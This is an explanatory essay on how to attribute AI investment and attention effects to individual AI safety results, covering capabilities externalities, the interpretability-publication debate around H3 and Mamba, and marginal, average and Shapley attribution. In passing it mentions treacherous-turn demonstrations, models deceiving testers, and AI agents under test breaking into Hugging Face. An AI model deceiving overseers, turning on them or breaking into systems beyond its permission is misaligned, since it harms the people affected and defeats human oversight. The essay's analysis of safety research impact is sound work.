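# Attributing Hype and Attention Effects to Individual AI Safety Results

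## How a safety result can draw attention to AI development

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Most of it interests only specialists, but occasionally a paper or demonstration reaches a much wider audience. If a safety paper goes viral and investment in AI rises over the following year, how much of the rise did the paper cause?

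If a safety paper draws money and talent into AI, that might count against the paper, because they can speed up development of the systems it was meant to make safer. A reviewer judging the paper's worth, or a funder deciding whether to pay for more like it, may therefore want to subtract something for this effect. How much to subtract is hard to say, because many other things will have happened in the same year. Researchers disagree over whether an identifiable share of what follows can be attributed to a single result (one finding, paper, demonstration or announcement being evaluated). Some also think the worry is too broad, since it would apply to any public discussion of AI's dangers.

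### Two routes to faster progress

A capabilities externality is an increase in general AI capabilities that comes as a side effect of safety work. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) compare two ways a researcher might raise a model's score on a safety measure. She might leave its general abilities, such as reasoning or accuracy on ordinary tasks, unchanged, or she might make the model smarter overall, which creates a capabilities externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not treat the extra intelligence as bad in itself. A smarter model may avoid some mistakes, but it may also do more damage in the wrong hands. They argue that a better safety score alone does not establish that the model is safer overall.

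Truthfulness is one of their examples. A developer can make a model more truthful by making its answers more accurate, by getting its stated confidence to match how often it is right, or by making it more honest. Accuracy is plainly a general capability, which a developer with no interest in safety would also want. Training on users' preferences has a similar drawback, because users prefer smarter models.

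An attention effect is a change in interest, talent or investment in AI that happens because people notice a safety result. For example, an investor might read that a model tried to deceive its testers and conclude, without opening the paper, that AI has become powerful enough to be worth buying. This externality differs from the technical kind, which arises when developers use a result's method and their systems get better as a result.

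Some safety work is meant to attract attention. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* is a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In the comments, readers argued about demonstrations of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well only until it can overpower its overseers. One commenter objected that searching for such a system partly means searching for the abilities that would make a future system lethal, but granted that a demonstration could be useful as "advertising" because it would make the danger vivid to other people. The reply was that researchers can avoid looking for new abilities by putting a weak system in a situation where it has the motive to turn on its overseers. If the reply is right, such a demonstration poses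 little risk of advancing dangerous abilities. It may still pose considerable risk by drawing attention to AI development, since attracting attention is much of the reason for building it.

The technical route is also far easier to measure. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend applying the method to a model and checking whether it raises scores that tend to go with general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs) or reward in Atari games. A paper could attract a lot of investment and still show no effect on this test if its method did nothing for a model's performance. The attention effect happens in people, and measuring it directly would require knowing what they would have done without the paper.

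The routes sometimes overlap. A method that makes models more capable also leads to more impressive products, and another forum post, *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, points out that more capable models draw more investment ("p(doom)" is the field's slang for the probability of catastrophe). Strictly, this investment belongs under the technical route because it results from using the method, even if it looks like hype. In practice, people disagree about how to classify it, especially for ChatGPT, the best-known case.

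### Who reacts to the news

Four audiences matter most. Investors may take a striking result as a sign that the technology works, and invest in AI companies sooner or at a higher price. Prospective researchers may choose AI over another field, and those who come because of a safety paper may not stay in safety. Executives at rival companies may decide that a competitor has pulled ahead and spend more to catch up. Policymakers may regulate AI, or fund more AI development because they worry that another country will get ahead.

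Money is the easiest of these responses to count, but not necessarily the most important. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant suspected that new people entering the field mattered more than any direct change to timelines, the expected time until very powerful AI systems exist. Another worried about the number of companies in the race, and argued that regulation would be much harder to start with both Microsoft and Google committed to AI. Someone replied that very large companies often welcome rules whose costs they can bear and smaller competitors cannot, and that a series of unsettling breakthroughs may turn the public in favour of regulation. These are guesses based on how companies and voters usually behave, and they lead to opposite conclusions about regulation.

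A more recent case provides slightly more evidence. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the incident gave AI companies much stronger commercial reasons to spend on safety. It also reports that the writer's friend, who does policy advocacy in Germany, often finds politicians shocked when he explains the details. This evidence is thin because it includes only one friend's impression and no spending figures. A break-in at a real company is also more alarming than most papers can be. Still, the case suggests that attention can bring money and political will to safety as well as to capabilities.

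### Why the effects run together

All four audiences respond to a general impression of AI, which many events shape. An investor who read about a safety demonstration in March, tried a new chatbot in April and saw a rival fund make a large profit in May could not reliably say which of them led to an investment in June.

The responses also come late. A student who changes course because of a paper may take years to publish anything. Large companies plan their spending for a year and revise the plan as they go, and the money may still go out late. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that in October Microsoft cut its expected 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. By the time a reaction shows up in anyone's accounts, dozens of newer results have been in the news.

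Attention also leads to more attention. News coverage helps a company raise money, the funding round gets more coverage, and a competitor that responds with a larger round gets more still. A small increase in attention at the right moment can therefore have a large effect.

Feedback can also dampen awareness of risk. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* describes a cycle in which visible incidents alarm companies and governments, safety efforts increase, incidents become rarer or less visible, and the alarm subsides. If awareness works like that, the lasting effect of one alarming result may be much smaller than its initial effect.

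Hendrycks and Mazeika, drawing on the work of engineers who study accidents, advise against looking for the "root cause" of a failure in a complex system and suggest asking how various factors contributed. A reviewer who demands a direct link between a paper and an averted disaster will overlook work that helps indirectly, for example by improving a laboratory's safety culture. But if reviewers can credit a safety paper for diffuse benefits, they can also blame it for diffuse harms. Asking how each factor contributed is better than looking for a single cause, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate how much each one contributed.

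### Would it have happened anyway?

There are two simple rules for attributing an effect to individual results. Marginal attribution assigns to a result the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Average attribution divides the total effect among all contributing results, either equally or by a weight such as visibility (how many people notice a result, and which people).

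Marginal and average attribution can give very different results. Suppose a dozen safety demonstrations with much the same message make the news in one year and together persuade investors to put more money into AI. Removing any one of them would barely change how much they invested, so marginal attribution assigns each demonstration almost none of the effect, while average attribution with equal shares assigns each a twelfth.

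Average attribution at least keeps the credit given to all causes from adding up to more than the total effect. One participant in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* complained that people credit each famous cause with so much influence that the total far exceeds what there is to explain. The participant's list of rival causes included the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the surprising effectiveness of transformers, the design behind modern language models. Together, the participant argued, such causes account for only 100 per cent of the variation in AI investment. Any share credited to a safety result has to fit within that total.

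Marginal attribution is difficult for a different reason. It requires someone to estimate what would have happened without the paper, and often a very similar paper would have appeared anyway. Replaceability is the degree to which a similar effect would have come about without the result, perhaps later. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* relies heavily on this idea. It argues that AI companies fund safety work until another dollar spent on safety brings them no more commercial benefit than another dollar spent on capabilities. On this view, they would have paid for commercially useful safety work in any case, so a researcher who does such work at an AI company changes almost nothing, except perhaps by doing it better than a less committed colleague.

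That argument concerns the benefits of safety work, but much of it also applies to attention. If another laboratory was about to publish the same finding, a good part of the publicity would have come anyway, though not necessarily all of it, because two papers with the same finding can get very different press coverage.

Replaceability can be partial. One suggestion in the RLHF discussion was to describe an effect as "moving how many dollars of investment how far forward in time". A hypothetical paper that brought a billion dollars into AI three months early would have a quite different effect from one that brought in a billion that would never have come otherwise.

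The equilibrium post also warns that people often define counterfactuals too narrowly, by imagining the paper gone and everything else unchanged. A fuller comparison would include what other researchers, companies and journalists would have done without the paper, which is much harder to estimate with any confidence.

### How much money there is to explain

Any share of AI investment attributed to a safety result would be a share of a very large sum. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, global corporate investment in AI reached $581.69 billion in 2025, 129.9 per cent more than the year before. That total consists of mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, public offerings and $344.66 billion in private investment, such as venture capital.

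The total fell from about $361 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2023, recovered to $253 billion in 2024 and then more than doubled. Our World in Data, which republishes the private-investment series, warns that single large deals can cause spikes and that interest rates and investor sentiment also affect the figures. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round in March 2025, more than a tenth of that year's private total.

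The private series also leaves out the very large sums companies spend on their own research and data centres. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together forecast capital expenditure of $720–740 billion for 2026, including data centres and their chips. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Capital expenditure covers whatever a company builds, so some of this has little to do with AI. The forecasts also cover a different year from Stanford HAI's totals and count different things, so the two can't meaningfully be added together.

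Executives decide how quickly their companies increase capital spending, and many investors would prefer that they not speed up. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) cites a Bank of America survey from November 2026 in which only 16 per cent of fund managers wanted companies to increase capital spending. A safety result that impressed the executives of four companies might therefore affect spending more than one that impressed most of Wall Street.

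If a safety result drew an extra $1 billion into AI in 2026, that would be a remarkable effect for a single paper, but it would equal about 0.14 per cent of what the four companies plan to spend. The low and high ends of their forecasts are $20 billion apart.

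## Deciding what is being judged: the finding, its publication, its promotion or a product built on it

A claim that one safety result drew an extra $1 billion into AI is incomplete without a baseline. The baseline could be a world in which nobody made the discovery, or one in which the researchers published the same paper but never contacted a journalist. The two baselines can give very different amounts.

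Epidemiologists have the same problem. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* defines an effect as a contrast between the outcomes of two different actions, so "the effect of smoking a pack a day" makes sense only with an alternative, stated or implied. Smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking, but can prevent it compared with smoking two packs a day.

A reviewer who wants to know the effect of a safety result therefore has four things to choose:

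1. The unit: the finding, its publication, its promotion, or a product that someone later built on it.
2. The alternative: what would have happened instead.
3. The outcome: dollars of investment, people entering the field, or weeks of change in timelines.
4. The period: an effect can be large after a month and gone after two years.

The alternative is the easiest to leave vague. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* discusses an argument by the epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman that "deaths due to obesity" has no definite value until someone specifies how people lose the weight, because exercise and liposuction may change a group's death rate by different amounts. A world "without the paper" is vague in the same way. The team might have worked on something else instead, or it might have finished the project and not published it.

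*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects to Hernán and Taubman's demand because meeting it would stop epidemiologists from treating obesity, or carrying a particular gene, as a cause of anything. That objection is reasonable for a historian asking broadly whether publicity about AI risk has contributed to investment. It is less helpful to a reviewer who wants to subtract a number from a paper's score, because that number depends on the alternative chosen.

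### One finding, released four ways

Suppose a team discovers a pattern of activity inside a chatbot that appears shortly before the chatbot misleads a user. For the table, suppose also that nobody else would have made the discovery. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| What the team does | People who hear of it within a year | Extra AI investment within a year, compared with keeping it unpublished |
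|---|---|---|
| Keeps it unpublished | 5 | $0 |
| Shares it privately | 40 | $0 |
| Publishes it quietly | 3,000 | $2 million |
| Publishes it with a press campaign | 4 million | $50 million |

The finding is the same in every row. A reviewer who judges the publication and campaign together will conclude that they drew $50 million into AI. One who judges only the campaign should compare it with quiet publication, which puts the campaign's effect at $48 million. Anyone who says that "the finding" drew $50 million into AI is attributing to the discovery money that was drawn mostly by the press office's campaign.

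In this example, private sharing attracts no investment, but it could still speed up capabilities development. One of the 40 recipients might work for an AI developer and use the team's method to fix a fault in training. That would be a technical externality, which avoiding publicity does little to prevent.

The period over which the campaign's effect is measured matters if a rival laboratory would have announced the same pattern six months later with an equally good campaign. The team's campaign then makes a difference over the first six months, but perhaps almost none over two years. A funder worried about the speed of AI development may care about those six months, while one worried about the eventual size of the industry may not.

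The choice of outcome also matters. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together would spend $50 million in about 36 minutes at the rate they plan for 2026. How much closer the campaign brought powerful AI, if at all, depends on who received the money and what they did with it, so 36 minutes is not an estimate of that effect. If the campaign also persuaded 50 doctoral students to take up interpretability, a reviewer who counts people might call it a success, while one who counts dollars might mark it down.

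A product adds more decisions by more people. Suppose a company builds a monitoring tool around the pattern and raises $300 million. Its engineers had to make the tool work, and its sales staff had to find buyers. Attributing the whole sum to the original paper treats everything the company did as an automatic result of the paper.

Promotion is also easy to confuse with the attention effect. Promotion is something people do, and the attention effect is only one way it can speed up AI. A press campaign can reach engineers who use the method as well as investors.

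*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) draws a related distinction between two of the ways true information can cause harm. An idea hazard arises when spreading a general idea creates a risk. An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to an idea increases the risk even though people already know it. A campaign for a paper that has been online for a year could be an attention hazard without revealing anything new. Bostrom's category covers attention to particularly potent ideas or data, so it is narrower than the attention effect, which includes an investor's general enthusiasm for AI.

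### The argument over publishing interpretability research

In 2023, safety researchers argued about these choices for mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers the computations inside a neural network. This work might one day let people check whether a model is deceiving them, but understanding how a network works also makes it easier to improve.

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two safety researchers, thought there was no general answer to whether safety research should be published. They proposed judging each project by how easily it could advance safety compared with capabilities. A project that finds one more circuit (a group of components that together do one job) carries very little risk. Methods that only detect whether a network represents some concept also seem fairly safe. A basic insight into how networks work is more dangerous, because it could change how developers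 design or train them. They wanted researchers to publish low-risk work widely, but to show work with high capabilities potential to a few trusted people first.

They also ranked the ways of releasing a result by effort and readership: a private document, a post on a safety forum, a public preprint, and a conference paper. Viral posts don't fit this ranking. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wrote up his work on "grokking", in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples. The work circulated widely among academics after his Twitter thread about it went viral. A reviewer who looks only at where a result appeared will miss promotion through social media.

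Hobbhahn and Chan considered hype but thought it mattered much less than the technical route. They expected interpretability to generate far less excitement than other AI work, and pointed out that some of the excitement might pull researchers away from capabilities work. They had no measurements to support either judgement.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research organisation, argued that some interpretability work should eventually be closed to outsiders. He reasoned that if the field ever became good enough to make a real difference to safety, its researchers would first come across serious capabilities improvements, so they would need to start working privately before then. In 2023 he did not think the field was close to that point, and he accepted that secrecy would slow its growth. He suggested a network across organisations whose members would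 share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He thought it was much more urgent to keep direct capabilities research private.

Soares was worried about the content of results, so a laboratory could follow his advice by withholding every dangerous insight and still run a press campaign for each harmless one. James Payor, a commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, objected to publicity itself. He thought that indiscriminate hype probably did net harm, because capabilities improvements seem easier to achieve than understanding, and far more people have reasons to pursue them. He preferred research workshops where the organisers choose whom to invite. Since he is comparing two kinds of promotion, an answer to him has to show that broad publicity is better than a good workshop, not just better than silence.

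Nanda replied that strong public work draws many researchers to interpretability problems, which could be a huge benefit. Payor answered that it also attracts people who design more capable models. An academic at the University of Melbourne added that colleagues in his department would publish papers regardless, many of them on capabilities. If interpretability drew some of these colleagues away, even a result useful for both safety and capabilities would be better than what they would otherwise have written.

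This is a good argument about people who already work on capabilities, but it doesn't cover a student who would have become a physicist and who might read about interpretability, move into machine learning and end up building products. Broad publicity presumably reaches both. Nobody in the discussion had figures for how many of each it brings in, or how many a workshop would have brought in for the same effort.

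### What the H3 designers took from interpretability

The participants had one concrete case to argue about, a language-model design called H3. A transformer compares each token (a word or part of a word) with the earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model instead carries forward a running summary, so its computation grows almost in proportion to the length. In 2022, state space models were still worse than transformers at language.

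In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used two small artificial tests to find out why. In the induction test, a model has to recall the token that followed a special symbol earlier in a sequence. In associative recall, it has to remember several pairs and supply the partner of a given item. Interpretability research motivated the choice of tests. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had argued that "induction heads", components that find an earlier match for the current token and copy what came after it, might account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt.

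Two existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did poorly on the tests, so Fu and colleagues built H3 to pass them. They then trained larger models on ordinary web text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Design | Induction test (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | – |
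| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | – |

How much H3 improved on earlier work depends on the comparison. On its own, it beat Gated State Spaces by 3.0 points and nearly matched the transformer. When H3 and Gated State Spaces each had two attention layers from the transformer, the gap between them shrank to 0.2 points.

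Interpretability research doesn't deserve all the credit for even the larger gap. Fu and colleagues trace associative recall to a 2016 paper, and they also name older state space models and a less compute-intensive form of attention as inspirations. The two tests were also an imperfect guide to performance on real text, where Gated State Spaces did better than S4D despite doing worse on both tests. FlashConv, a separate part of the project, is a faster algorithm that adapts established signal processing methods to modern chips, so it would be odd to credit induction heads with it.

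Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3 in *Hyena Hierarchy* and again drew on interpretability for their tests. Their design matched a transformer's perplexity with about 20 per cent less computation, in a model that was tiny by commercial standards, with 335 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post, presented H3 as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. The writer doubted that H3 or Hyena would shorten timelines much, but took the risks of publishing more seriously because of them. Chan replied in the comments that capabilities researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, and that as far as he knew, none of those advances had reached the best models. He thought H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction, but granted that a single lasting advance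 could have a very large effect.

Another commenter counted more papers applying interpretability to capabilities than to alignment, and concluded that the field looked harmful overall. He argued that capabilities work was easier and had more people doing it, so it would benefit more from any new insight. Someone else pointed out that this doesn't follow, because if there are already many easy ways to improve a model, one more may hardly help.

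Part of this disagreement comes from measuring different outcomes. The post's writer asked whether interpretability had influenced a capabilities paper at all, and it plainly had. Chan asked whether the influence had reached leading models, so both could be right about H3.

A later state space model, Mamba, matched strong transformers for training efficiency and was much more efficient to run, and its designers named interpretability among their inspirations. Chan wrote in 2024 that this line of work was the strongest argument for concrete capabilities externalities from interpretability, and that his earlier case for thinking such advances very unlikely to improve leading models now felt substantially weaker. He still gave interpretability little of the credit, because researchers had been testing models on toy tasks for years. A reviewer who had finished assessing the induction heads work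 before Mamba would have recorded a smaller effect.

Nearly all of this influence is technical. The H3 designers used the content of interpretability research to decide what their model should be able to do. A popular thread may have drawn their attention to that research, in which case promotion helped cause the externality, but the externality was still technical. Nobody in the discussion named anyone who had invested in AI because of induction heads.

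The clearest attention effect was instead among safety researchers. According to Chan, their worry about H3 on Twitter led to his conversation with Hobbhahn and then to the pair's post on publishing. H3 is therefore decent evidence that safety research can help capabilities researchers, but it provides almost none that publicity for safety research draws money into AI.

### Publication since 2023

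Anthropic, whose work had prompted much of the argument, kept publishing, sometimes quietly. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), for example, its interpretability team posted early ideas on a public website for researchers active in the field, and asked readers to treat them like a colleague's brief remarks at a lab meeting.

In 2025 the team published a much fuller account of its methods for tracing how a model reaches an answer. It reported that the methods gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried, and that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Soares's argument depends on how close the field is to real understanding, and by the team's own account it was still a long way off. Outsiders can't tell from the publications how cautious Anthropic is, because they don't see what it decides to hold back.

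### Past results and future decisions

A reviewer may want to know whether last year's paper drew money into AI, while a funder may want to know whether to pay for a press campaign next spring. These two questions need different comparisons.

*The Probability of Causation* (2017) explains the difference with an example. Ann is deciding whether to take aspirin. In a trial, 30 per cent of people who took it recovered, against 12 per cent of those who did not. If Ann resembles the people in the trial, that is all she needs to know, and other things being equal she should take it.

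Suppose Ann takes aspirin and recovers. The trial can't show whether the aspirin caused her recovery, because she might have recovered anyway. Imagine 100 people like Ann, of whom 30 would recover with aspirin and 12 without it. If those 12 are all among the 30, aspirin made the difference for the other 18, or 60 per cent of those who recovered after taking it. If none of the 12 are among the 30, because aspirin would have stopped them from recovering, it made the difference for all 30. The probability that aspirin cured Ann is therefore between 60 and 100 per cent. A larger trial of the same kind would not narrow that range, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the aspirin.

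Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, concludes that some form of counterfactual reasoning appears unavoidable in judging the causes of a past event, though not in assessing the future effects of an action. The reviewer, like Ann after her recovery, is asking about a past event, but she has no trial to draw on. She has one paper and one year, and has to work out how that year would have gone otherwise. The funder can ask what each option open to her, such as a campaign, a workshop or neither, would do on average.

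The funder's task is still hard because researchers tend to promote the findings they expect to impress people, so promoted papers might have attracted more attention than others even without a campaign. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) describes a similar problem in medicine, where the effect of wanting a treatment can be hard to separate from the effect of getting it.

A verdict on a past result may also be a poor guide to the next one, for example if the earlier paper was the first to make its point and the next would be the thirteenth. Hobbhahn and Chan warn against underestimating the next result. They expect a few findings to have most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

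The funder can also still choose to have the finding shared privately and published later. The reviewer no longer has that option, because publication can't be undone. If another month of private discussion might reveal a dangerous use, waiting has some value even if the team expects to publish eventually.

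## Dividing a shared effect: marginal, average and Shapley attribution

A reviewer who knows what she is judging, and what to compare it with, still has to separate its effect from the effects of everything else that happened that year. Suppose that four safety results appear. One goes viral and attracts 3 units of attention, while three quieter ones attract 1 unit each. Investors put an extra $10 billion into AI if total attention reaches 4 units, and nothing extra if it falls short. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the other illustrations about AI investment below.)

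Together the results attract 6 units, which is enough to bring in the $10 billion. The viral result's share could be all, three quarters or half of that money, depending on the attribution rule.

### Three rules applied to the same year

Call the group of all four results N, and let v(S) stand for the extra investment that would follow if only the results in some group S appeared. Here v(N) is $10 billion. Marginal attribution removes one result and leaves the others in place:

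Marginal effect of a result = v(N) − v(N without that result)

Without the viral result, the other three attract only 3 units and the investors stay away, so the viral result's marginal effect is the full $10 billion. Removing any one of the quiet results still leaves 5 units, which is more than enough to bring in the investors, so each quiet result has a marginal effect of $0.

Average attribution starts from the total and divides it by weight:

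Average share of a result = v(N) × its weight ÷ the sum of all the weights

With equal weights, each of the four results gets $2.5 billion. Weighting by visibility gives the viral result half of the total, or $5 billion, and each quiet one a sixth, or about $1.67 billion. Measuring visibility is a separate problem.

A contributor's Shapley value is its marginal effect averaged over every order in which the contributors could have arrived. In each order of the four results, the one that brings total attention to 4 units gets credit for the whole $10 billion. The viral result does this unless it comes first, because it needs at least one quiet result before it. It comes first in a quarter of the orders, so its Shapley value is $7.5 billion. A quiet result gets the credit only when it comes second, right after the viral one. This happens in one order out of twelve, so each quiet result's Shapley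 value is about $0.83 billion.

The general formula gives the same answer without listing all the orders:

Shapley value of a result = the sum, over every group S that excludes it, of [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with the result) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of contributors and s is the number in group S. An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 (0! counts as 1). The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before the result. For example, one particular quiet result comes before the viral one, and the other two after it, in 1! × 2! ÷ 4! = 1/12 of the orders.

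| Rule | Viral result | Each quiet result | Sum of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | $10bn | $0 | $10bn |
| Average, equal weights | $2.5bn | $2.5bn | $10bn |
| Average, weighted by visibility | $5bn | $1.67bn | $10bn |
| Shapley | $7.5bn | $0.83bn | $10bn |

Average and Shapley shares always add up to the total, but marginal effects do so here only by coincidence. If investors needed all 6 units, removing any of the four results would lose the money, and the marginal effects would add up to $40 billion. If they needed only 3 units, the viral result would be enough by itself and so would the three quiet ones together, so every marginal effect would be $0.

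The Shapley values in that last case are still $7.5 billion and $0.83 billion. This stability is an advantage when nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. Moving the threshold from 4 units to 3 cuts the viral result's marginal effect from $10 billion to zero but does not change its Shapley value.

That stability requires a lot of guesswork. To find one marginal effect, a reviewer has to imagine how the year would have gone without that result. To find a Shapley value among four results, she needs a figure for each of the 16 possible groups of results, including the group with none of them. With 20 results, there are more than a million groups. Statisticians can reduce the arithmetic by sampling groups at random, but the reviewer would still have to guess what investors would have done if only the results in each sampled group had appeared. Average attribution needs only the total and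 the weights, although finding the total also requires imagining a year in which none of the results appeared.

### Who counts as a contributor

Suppose that the viral result spread because of a clever experiment, a video of it and a press release, and that it would have attracted no attention if any one of them had been missing. A reviewer who wants to credit the right people might list these three parts separately, which makes six contributors instead of four.

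Now the $10 billion requires all three parts and at least one quiet result. A quiet result completes this requirement only if the three parts come first in the order (a 1 in 20 chance) and it comes fourth (a 1 in 3 chance once they do). Its Shapley value falls to a sixtieth of $10 billion, about $0.17 billion. The three quiet results now get $0.5 billion in total, and the three parts of the viral one get $9.5 billion.

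Although investors behave exactly as before, the viral result's share has risen from $7.5 billion to $9.5 billion because the reviewer described it in more detail. Equal shares have the same weakness, since the viral result's share would rise from one quarter of the total to three sixths. Visibility-weighted shares avoid this problem if the parts divide the original 3 units, because their combined share then stays at $5 billion.

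Sempere's *Shapley values*, a widely discussed defence of the rule, shows the same thing with an invented example about vaccination. A state of 10 million people spends $60 million and vaccinates 30 per cent of them. A charity then spends $100,000 on reminders, which raises the rate to 35 per cent. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity's Shapley value is half of the extra 500,000 vaccinations, at a cost of $0.40 each. If the government counts as ten separate agencies, all of them necessary, the charity is credited with only an eleventh of the extra vaccinations, at $2.20 each. The charity is better value than the government either way, but its cost per vaccination is more than five times higher in the second case, even though it did the same work.

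For AI investment, the hardest choice is what to do with everything that isn't a safety result. Suppose that a popular chatbot came out in the same year as the original four results and attracted 4 units of attention by itself. A reviewer could treat it in three ways:

- Leave it out altogether, in which case the viral result's Shapley value is $7.5 billion.
- Add it as a fifth contributor. The viral result's Shapley value is then $3 billion, and the chatbot's is $5.5 billion.
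- Treat it as part of the background, as something that was going to happen anyway. Attention has then reached the threshold before any safety result appears, and the viral result's Shapley value is $0.

The first is a mistake, because it ignores a cause the reviewer knows about. The choice between the other two depends on what the number is for. Someone dividing responsibility among everyone who contributed to a boom would include the chatbot, while someone asking what safety researchers could have changed would take it as given. Neither figure is more accurate, but a reviewer who compares two papers should at least use the same list of contributors for both.

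### When each new result adds less

Attention usually affects investment by degrees. Investors may be surprised by the first alarming demonstration but learn little from the tenth. A simple formula for this diminishing effect is I(n) = 10 ln(1 + n), where I(n) is the extra investment, in billions of dollars, after n equally visible results, and ln is the natural logarithm, which grows more slowly as n increases.

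Under this formula, the first result adds $6.93 billion and the second adds $4.05 billion. The tenth adds $0.95 billion, bringing the total to $23.98 billion. The average is $2.40 billion per result, which is also each result's Shapley value because the ten are interchangeable.

Marginal attribution gives $0.95 billion to each of the ten results, even though the first drew in $6.93 billion on the day it appeared. Without the first result, the second would have taken its place, each later result would have moved up one, and the year would have ended with nine results instead of ten. Beyond its $0.95 billion, the first result only drew the money in sooner, which matters if the others came much later.

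The ten marginal effects add up to about $9.5 billion, which leaves some $14.4 billion that isn't attributed to any single result. This remainder is the effect of having a series of demonstrations at all, which removing any one of them doesn't reveal. A funder deciding whether to pay for all ten or none should use the average, because she should expect to draw in $23.98 billion, or $2.40 billion for each. If she has already paid for ten and is considering an eleventh, the average is far too high, and she should expect $0.87 billion.

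### Sempere's case for Shapley values

Sempere's main objection to marginal effects is that people who each try to maximise their own can do badly as a group. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. One project costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit. Two others cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If Alice and Bob jointly fund the first project, each has a marginal effect of 15, because it would fail without either of them. If they fund the two cheaper projects, each has a marginal effect of only 10. So they choose the first project and produce 15 units, when they could have produced 20. Maximising their Shapley values would have led them to choose the separate projects, which give each of them a value of 10, compared with 7.5 for the joint project.

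Marginal effects can also be too small. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, and if either had never lived, the other would still have invented it. The marginal effect of each is zero, which leaves nobody responsible for calculus, whereas the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

Another of Sempere's examples is closer to the worry about safety research. In it, ten people each reproduce GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and make it freely available. The first release causes all the harm, which amounts to 10 million units. Each person has a marginal effect of zero, because the other nine would have released the model anyway. The Shapley value assigns each person responsibility for 1 million units.

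Marginal attribution also assigns no blame to the teams behind a dozen similar safety demonstrations. That is a good reason not to use realised marginal effects to share out blame, because careful and reckless groups would all score zero.

Sempere also has a mathematical argument. The Shapley value is the only rule with these properties:

1. The shares add up to the total effect.
2. Contributors who make the same difference to every group get equal shares.
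3. If the effect comes in two steps, a contributor's share of the whole is the sum of its shares in the two steps.
4. A contributor that never makes a difference to any group gets nothing.

Visibility-weighted averages don't satisfy the last of these. A result that thousands of people shared online but no investor noticed would get part of the $10 billion because it was popular.

The uniqueness proof is correct, but it doesn't show that an attribution method should have these properties. An introductory forum post, also called *Shapley values*, says that there is no mathematically "correct" way to assign credit, and recommends the Shapley value because its properties are sensible. The proof also takes the list of contributors as given, so it can't be used to decide whether the chatbot or the press release belongs on that list.

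### Credit and decisions

The post *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* went further than Sempere and called the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for situations involving cooperation. Its main example was the race for a COVID-19 vaccine. Suppose three teams each have an independent 50 per cent chance of success. A team makes the difference only if it succeeds and both others fail, which has a probability of 12.5 per cent. The three teams' marginal effects add up to 37.5 per cent of a vaccine's value, although the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5 per cent. The post warned that funders who looked only at each team's 12.5 per cent might reject all three, even when a vaccine was clearly worth paying for.

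A commenter replied that 12.5 per cent is the right figure as long as the other two teams are going ahead. If they might drop out, a funder has to use a higher figure, because her team is more likely to be the only one that succeeds. If all three funders want the same thing, they can choose the best number of teams together.

The commenter then gave a case in which Shapley values lead to a worse decision. Suppose a vaccine is worth 8 units and each team costs 2. One team produces an expected gain of 2 units, because a 50 per cent chance of success is worth 4. Two teams also produce 2 units, because a 75 per cent chance is worth 6 and they cost 4. Three teams produce only 1 unit, yet when all three are candidates, each has a Shapley value of a third of a unit. If every team with a positive Shapley value goes ahead, all three do, and half of the possible gain is lost. Someone else objected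 that a positive value shows only that taking part is better than doing nothing, and that the teams would also compare it with their other options. That comparison would keep a team out only if it had something better to do.

Another participant argued that people should use Shapley values only to assign credit, and make decisions by asking what would happen under each option. The post's author eventually agreed that Shapley values were the wrong tool for choosing what to fund, and edited the post. But the author still thought that "just model counterfactuals better" did not much help funders who had to guess at each other's plans.

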